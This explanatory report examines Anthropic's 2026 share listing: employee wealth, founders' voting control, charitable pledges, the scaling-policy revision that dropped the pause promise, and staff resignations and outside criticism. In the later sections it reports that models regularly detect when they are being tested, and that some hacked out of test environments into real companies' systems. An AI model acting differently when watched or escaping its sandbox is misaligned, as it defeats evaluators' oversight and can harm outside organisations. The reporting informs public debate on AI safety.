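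Charities also remember FTX, whose collapse wiped out grants they had been counting on. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats and donates to effective altruist causes, told Transformer that gifts of Anthropic stock would be safer because, even if the industry crashed, nobody could claw back money that employees had earned honestly and already given away. A crash would still reduce the value of any shares employees had not yet donated.

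### What the listing was worth to staff

Anthropic's employees held about $232 billion of equity at the listing price, or $44 million each on average, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. The average is a poor measure of a typical employee's stake, because the earliest staff own so much more than anyone else. The prospectus does not disclose individual holdings below the top executives, so two research firms built models to estimate them.

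| Estimate | More than $1 million | More than $10 million | More than $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill.com | about 5,100 | about 2,800 | about 600 |
| Sacra | about 2,800 | not given | not given |

Hill.com's figures imply that 96% of the staff are millionaires and that more than half hold over $10 million. Sacra found far fewer millionaires, even though it included former employees. It counted only vested equity, before tax, and assumed a valuation of $1.35 trillion, a tenth below the listing value. Hill.com presumably included shares that employees have yet to earn. Most employees had been there for less than a year, so the difference between vested and total equity is large. Sacra's number is a better estimate of how many people could resign as millionaires, because Hill.com's presumably includes employees who will become millionaires only if they stay.

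Even on Sacra's count, the listing brought ordinary staff unusually large gains. By comparison, SpaceX's listing in June, after more than two decades in business, reportedly created about 4,400 millionaires in a workforce of 22,000, or one in five. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised for an administrative assistant at $140,000 to $190,000 a year plus equity, and the person hired may well be a multimillionaire.

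Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that an employee awarded options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million once the options vested. Options that Anthropic granted through 2023 cost an average of 52 cents a share to exercise. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, received 14 million options in 2024 at $1.30 each, now worth roughly $1 billion.

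Little of this was cash. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* noted that it is unclear how many employees could sell on the first day, or did. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering itself, or 1.4% of their holding, for about $280 million before fees and taxes. TechCrunch calculated that they had probably aimed for $250 million each at the middle of the original price range and got more because the price rose.

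Those sales don't conflict with the pledge, since every founder still has far more than enough shares to give away 80%. But the sales have already given the founders lasting personal wealth, while the value of most of what they promised to charity still depends on the share price.

### Votes and pledges

Anthropic's founders have arranged their holdings so that they could donate every ordinary share they own and still hold a majority of the vote. Shareholders normally lose votes when they give away shares, but the founders' 50.1% comes from a single Class F share and doesn't depend on how much of the company they own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

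The seven founders hold the Class F share through a joint company in which each has one vote, and The Straits Times reported that a majority directs it. Four founders can therefore cast all 50.1% of the votes, even if the other three disagree. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complained that public shareholders would have "zero voice" in running the company. Those shareholders do have votes, but these can decide a general matter only if the founders fail to agree on how to cast theirs.

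Employees also have special voting shares, called Class E. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes them as intended for employees other than the founders, with votes on limited matters and no claim on profits. thezvi found from the prospectus that employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Someone who pledges 50,000 shares would have about ten times the Class E voting power of someone who pledges 5,000, and someone who pledges nothing would have little or none.

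Linking votes to pledges gives influence to people who have shown that they will give money away, and it lets them donate shares without losing their say. But it also favours those who had the most to give. If Class E votes follow pledged shares exactly, staff hired before 17 May 2024 have about two-thirds of the votes. The several thousand people who joined in 2026 have very few, however much they care about safety, because most of their equity has not vested.

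These votes would matter if the founders and employees ever voted together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which thezvi believes they can do. Most of those employees would be early donors, who are probably more committed to the mission than average but are also closer to the founders and less likely to oppose them.

Class E shares expire when the founders' Class F share does, so employees would lose their pledge-based votes when most of the founders have left. Anthropic's directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Staggered terms make it harder for a hostile buyer to replace the board quickly.

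### Do pledges weaken the financial motive?

Before the listing, Dario Amodei told investors that Anthropic hired people who were "oriented toward the public benefit", not "jerks", Weinberg reported. The pledges partly support this. A typical founder owns about 243 million shares, so each $1 rise in the share price adds $243 million to her wealth, of which she keeps $49 million if she gives away 80%. But someone who already expects to keep $4 billion has little personal use for either sum, so greed was not a very good explanation for the founders' behavior even before the pledges.

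But the other $194 million goes to causes she cares about, and she may want it for them more than she ever wanted it for herself. At the rate GiveWell estimated for a malaria charity, one extra dollar on the share price would let the seven founders save more than 300,000 people. No charity could spend their billions that efficiently, and the founders have not said they will give the money to malaria work. Still, a donor who reasons this way could believe that delaying a model would lead to deaths, and could support a risky release with a clear conscience.

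For early employees, the match makes the share price matter even more. If the employee with 100,000 vested shares pledges nothing, a one-dollar rise is worth $100,000 to her. If she pledges half, it is worth $50,000 to her and $200,000 to her charities, so two and a half times as much money depends on Anthropic's success. If the match also covers shares that vest later, resigning on principle would cost both her and her charities money.

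Donors who worry mainly about AI may see it differently. If an employee thinks a careless release could kill everyone, neither a donation nor a high share price would make up for it. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety research and groups linked to effective altruism, so many of the donors probably hold some version of this view. Their pledges would push them towards a reckless decision only if they had persuaded themselves that the risk was small. A pledge could make that easier to believe, because it lets people who profit from the race feel that the profit is for a good cause.

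Recipients that review Anthropic's safety claims could also face the conflict of interest that Holden Karnofsky acknowledged. Anthropic's safety policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a nonprofit that depends on gifts from its staff might technically meet this rule and still lose income whenever the shares fell. One user of the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted by Transformer, predicted that donors in the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities that suited their interests. Transformer wrote that groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development, were unlikely to receive much.

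Donors could reduce most of these conflicts by having their charitable accounts sell Anthropic shares and buy other investments sooner. The donors' causes would then no longer depend on the company's success, and a reviewer paid from such an account would not lose money by criticising Anthropic. The founders could also make their pledges binding and let someone outside Anthropic choose which safety groups to fund. Until they do, the largest of these pledges depends on the seven founders remaining willing to keep it, and the amount they can give depends on the share price of the company they run.

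## 2026: resignations, internal dissent and the break with outside safety groups

In 2026, critics charged that Anthropic breaks its own safety rules, that it has weakened those rules, and that its strategy of building frontier AI is wrong. News reports often grouped the witnesses together, but their accounts support different charges, and some witnesses reject conclusions that other people drew from their words.

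### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

According to Landymore's *Doom and Gloom*, Mrinank Sharma had led the Safeguards Research Team since Anthropic formed it in early 2025. He left on 9 February 2026, after about two years at the company, and published his letter to colleagues online as *Why I Left Anthropic*.

Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in society and at Anthropic, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He also warned that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. But he praised his colleagues' kindness and their willingness to make difficult decisions. He was proud of his work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter their users, and of defences the company had put into use against AI-assisted bioterrorism.

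He did not say which values were under pressure, who applied the pressure or whether the company gave in. In a footnote he said he had written about this in more detail in two internal documents but could not share them because of confidentiality agreements. One was about strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through internal transparency and accountability, so he evidently thought the company could improve.

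The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* took the letter to suggest that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles. The article's examples, money from authoritarian governments and work with the defense department, did not come from the letter. Sharma described the pressure as constant and did not say it had grown. He also had personal reasons for leaving, including a wish to write and perhaps study poetry.

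VKTR's *A World in Peril* linked Sharma's exit to other recent departures, including those of Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, who said they were leaving to "start something new". People often leave technology companies for that reason, so these two departures don't support Sharma's complaint.

### The end of the promise to pause

On 24 February, fifteen days after Sharma's last day, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Sharma's letter does not mention the policy, and the timing alone does not show that the two events are related.

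Under the original policy, as GovAI summarised it, Anthropic had to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The table compares the two versions.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic must pause | Anthropic must explain the gap in a public report and judge whether the benefits justify the risk |
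| Rivals carry on without safeguards | Makes no difference | Generally frees Anthropic from any duty to delay |
| Plans for future safeguards | Requirements for training and launching models | Public goals, on which Anthropic grades itself |

Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must match their safety before continuing.

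Neither promise would apply if three companies, including Anthropic, were each about to build such a model and one of the other two was careless, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not every rival would be safe. The old promise would have mattered most in this case, because a company free to choose would be most tempted to continue.

Anthropic now believes that stopping alone in such a case could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its other reasons were that governments had acted slowly and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

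The thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

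Anthropic said it could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy. To its credit, it changed the text openly instead. But it acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen when it gave up the promise.

The company's own review provides another argument against the change. Anthropic credited the old policy with forcing it to develop stronger safeguards by making them a requirement for launching models. The new goals are meant to create similar pressure, but missing one does not block a launch. By 2 April Anthropic had met two of them by starting some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. This work is useful but was unlikely to conflict with a product deadline.

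#### How staff and outsiders reacted

Holden Karnofsky, who had led the revision, gave the fullest public defence by an employee. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself.

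Some employees had apparently encouraged that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled talking to Anthropic staff about whether the company had promised not to push AI capabilities forward. In almost every conversation, the employees contrasted any such vague promise with the scaling policy, which they called an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. If this one person's memory of private conversations is accurate, some of Anthropic's staff had believed in the commitment more firmly than its wording justified.

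In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treated the revision as a matter of trust and noted that Karnofsky had not worked at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of the same title asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance.

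### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pre-training, announced his resignation on X on 8 September. He had been at Anthropic for four months. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives his time at the lab as three years in its headline, but that figure includes his time at OpenAI.

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible as they were (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

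According to Stanciuc, he thought Anthropic's safety work was inadequate for the pressure the company was under, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but feared it might later skip steps in its oversight. He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead.

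Coxon worked at both companies, so his account is useful evidence of how their staff differ. It is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic follows its safety procedures, because he had joined recently and worked on making models more capable. He named no rule that the company had broken. He also said that the models now regularly detect when someone is testing them. If a model behaves well only because it detects a test, the test reveals little about how it will behave elsewhere.

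In the reply where he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, Evan Hubinger also said he believed his employer, Anthropic, was "trying its best". But he said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" find one.

Hubinger's percentage drew most of the attention, but it is not very different from other experts' estimates. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance that losing control of advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe outcome, though Hubinger's figure covers only ten years. Hubinger's admission about the missing plan is more damaging, because Anthropic builds frontier models partly to learn how to make them safe.

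Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, also replied, stressing that he spoke only for himself. He wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers could nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but had no reliable way to align them. He said companies continued because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

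Marks also mentioned models that had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies' systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed such incidents that summer and said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring. Concern about the pace of development extended beyond the people who resigned. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at Anthropic, had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. But signing a joint letter is much easier than quitting, and calling for such tools does not amount to asking one's own employer to stop.

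#### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's announcement, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) described the essay's three steps: permanent, employee-level access for independent evaluators, shared safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and international cooperation.

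Anthropic committed to provide the access regardless of what its rivals did, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, which is a small success for the race to the top. But access lets outsiders see more of what a company is doing without requiring it to slow down, and the other two steps depend on rivals and governments. The revised scaling policy likewise separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for everyone.

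The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reported the less generous view that the companies had used Coxon's post to highlight their own safety efforts just when they needed money from new shareholders. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of extinction distracted from present dangers, such as the military use of AI. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. The commercial motive is plausible, but it does not explain Hubinger's reply very well, since few companies would choose to publicize that they have no plan.

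### Amodei's list of sacrifices

Amodei gave his fullest defence in his October reply to Nathan Calvin. He answered Calvin's nine complaints with a list of his own from the past year, and argued that it far outweighed them. Mowshowitz summarised its contents:

- helping to pass SB 53 when supporting regulation was politically risky
- very strict filters against biological weapons
- delaying the release of Mythos
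- publishing the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*
- refusing the Pentagon's terms
- supporting controls on exports
- refusing to sell to companies based in China
- publishing extensive reports on its models
- giving 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund

Amodei said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. He also said the biological filters responded to a real threat, because the company had seen worrying trial results and had blocked possible attempts to use its models for weapons. He acknowledged that a cynic could find an ulterior motive for every item. Mowshowitz accepted that the decisions had been expensive and were not sinister schemes, but he thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

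The list is good evidence that Anthropic gives up money and political favour for its principles. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms and sold to Chinese customers. But most items concern who may use Claude, what the law should require or what the company discloses. The Mythos delay held back a model's release, but nothing else on the list clearly slowed Anthropic's development of stronger models.

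Calvin complained mostly about that speed. He pointed to Anthropic's in-house chip team, its deals for $500 billion of computing and its heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research. He noted that Claude now led 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei said these were ordinary business and predated his September essay. Calvin also criticised a separate compliance framework because it contained no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei defended both the framework and the revised scaling policy as necessary for flexibility.

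Both lists can therefore be accurate. Anthropic made costly decisions about how people may use its AI while spending enormous sums to make it more powerful. Amodei sees no contradiction, because his "race to the top" strategy depends on staying at the frontier.

### The week of the share listing

The strongest public attack came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety, a US research and advocacy group, published the MisAnthropic Statement. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 prominent signatories at first, and the center's *AISN #86* reported more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

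The signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control, of undercutting its own safety pledges, and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* connected the complaint about pledges with the February policy change. It also reported the center's allegation that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. That allegation seems to conflict with Amodei's account of SB 53, though they could both be true if they concern different bills or different clauses in one bill.

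The signatories disagree about much else. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) lists the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI. Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, also signed. This mix suggests that distrust of Anthropic extends beyond people who want to slow AI down, though someone like Verdon may have signed mainly because he dislikes the regulation Anthropic supports. Exame also pointed out that the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models.

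The physicist Max Tegmark, another signatory, contrasted Anthropic's public warnings with its private enthusiasm for self-improving AI, which he said it presented to investors as a competitive advantage. Anthropic also described this advantage in its public prospectus, as a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Tegmark therefore overstates the difference between its public and private positions, but this doesn't affect his underlying complaint that the company is selling shares by promoting a process it calls dangerous.

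The Center for AI Safety also tried to explain why safety groups had criticised Anthropic so little before. It blamed a "halo effect" and the fear of losing grants or future jobs. It claimed that Anthropic's leaders had built most of the field and were "roughly its sole funder". That exaggerates their role, since Dustin Moskovitz has long funded much of the field through Coefficient Giving. The fear may still be real, especially now that Anthropic's founders and staff have tens of billions of dollars to give away.

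Other groups were already treating Anthropic the same way as its competitors. On 12 November Public Citizen and three other advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to prevent what they called an "unlawful path to disaster".

On the day of Anthropic's listing, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI autonomously builds stronger AI. Coxon spoke to the crowd. In New York, Daniela Amodei told the audience at the Nasdaq that Anthropic's "safety-first" culture set it apart from other technology companies.

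#### Former employees in the press

Nine days later Nolan published the article, in which five unnamed sources, three of them former employees, described a safety culture under strain. Their description was general and does not prove that growth caused the company to break a rule or release a dangerous model.

In the harshest quotation in Nolan's article, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The remark suggests that the company's standing has fallen far among some safety researchers, though Adler was reporting his acquaintances' opinions. A company spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

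Other former employees described nearly the opposite problem. In NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an opinion column, they said it was difficult to disagree with the company's prevailing view on existential risk in conversations with colleagues. The columnist worried that the founders would share the same blind spots. If both groups of former employees are right, people at Anthropic may still be expected to believe in the danger even as that belief affects their daily work less. The awkward lunch Ivan Vendrov remembered from 2022 suggests that a milder version of this pressure dates back to the company's first products.

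### The delay announced on 30 November

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. His October list had included few decisions of this kind. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

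Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. The effect is presumably small partly because smaller-scale research continues, so Anthropic's staff can still find improvements for the later training run.

Amodei's stated purpose for the delay was to improve security and alignment before training. Six weeks could be valuable if staff use it to fix a serious weakness, even though, by this estimate, it gives the world very little extra time. The estimate also leaves out the 14-day wait, which may matter more over time because it recurs with every new model and affects the use of Claude to build its successors, the practice the protesters wanted to ban.

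The pause on releases is easier to recognise as a sacrifice, because Anthropic cannot sell a model it has not released and its new shareholders could react immediately. The pause also weakens the claim that the February revision ended the company's willingness to stop. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it did so in November. But its leaders can end a voluntary pause whenever they want, whereas the old promise was supposed to hold even when they would rather continue.

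### Which charge the evidence supports

The table shows what each witness contributes to the three charges.

| Witness | Anthropic breaks its rules | Anthropic has weakened its rules | The strategy is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Names no breach | Describes pressure on values, not changes to rules | Does not say |
| Coxon | Had not seen safety compromised | Fears future corner-cutting | Supports |
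| Hubinger and Marks | Name no breach | Do not say | Confirm the danger, but still work there |
| Nolan's unnamed sources | Name no breach | Describe strain on the culture | Do not say |
| MisAnthropic signatories | Accuse it of undercutting pledges | Support | Support |
| Anthropic | Admits small breaches in 2024 | Admits dropping the unilateral commitment | Rejects |

Anthropic itself reported the best-documented breaches. In October 2024 it said that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, had left some basic techniques out of others and had not designed the tests in one area to provide the required safety margin. It had also changed a test without updating the policy, which it considered an ambiguous case. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. They are minor, and a company that wanted to hide its mistakes would not have published them. But Anthropic responded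 in part by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse.

Critics in *What could be more topical on the EAF* allege misleading statements to stakeholders and more serious broken promises. None of the employees who spoke under their own names in 2026 described a specific violation of the scaling policy. Confidentiality could be hiding one, since Sharma's documents, for example, are unpublished.

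The charge that Anthropic has weakened its rules is much better supported, and the evidence for it starts before 2026. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before it built models at the level below. In May, the same month it put its next security standard into effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to withstand. It argued that relatively few employees were capable of stealing a model, a justification that becomes less convincing as the workforce grows. Anthropic later removed its promise to pause.

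The revised policy has fewer rules that would force Anthropic to stop, but the company now discloses more about the risks it takes. Since February, it has had to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In April, it also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers.

The campaigner Holly Elmore objects to Anthropic's whole strategy. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she argues that it is wrong for anyone to build superintelligence without scientific consensus on its safety and the public's consent. She thinks Anthropic does additional harm by persuading people that a company with good values can build it safely. Her objection depends less on Anthropic's conduct than other critics' objections do, because it would still apply if the company followed its scaling policy and improved it.

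Anthropic replies that someone will build these systems anyway, so it is better to have a careful company at the frontier than none. The strength of this argument depends partly on how hard alignment turns out to be. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks very good if its methods can solve the problem with enough care and competence, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if they cannot. Hubinger doesn't yet know of a plan that would work and is staying to look for one. Coxon agrees with him about the danger, but left because he does not think companies should keep racing while they look for a plan.
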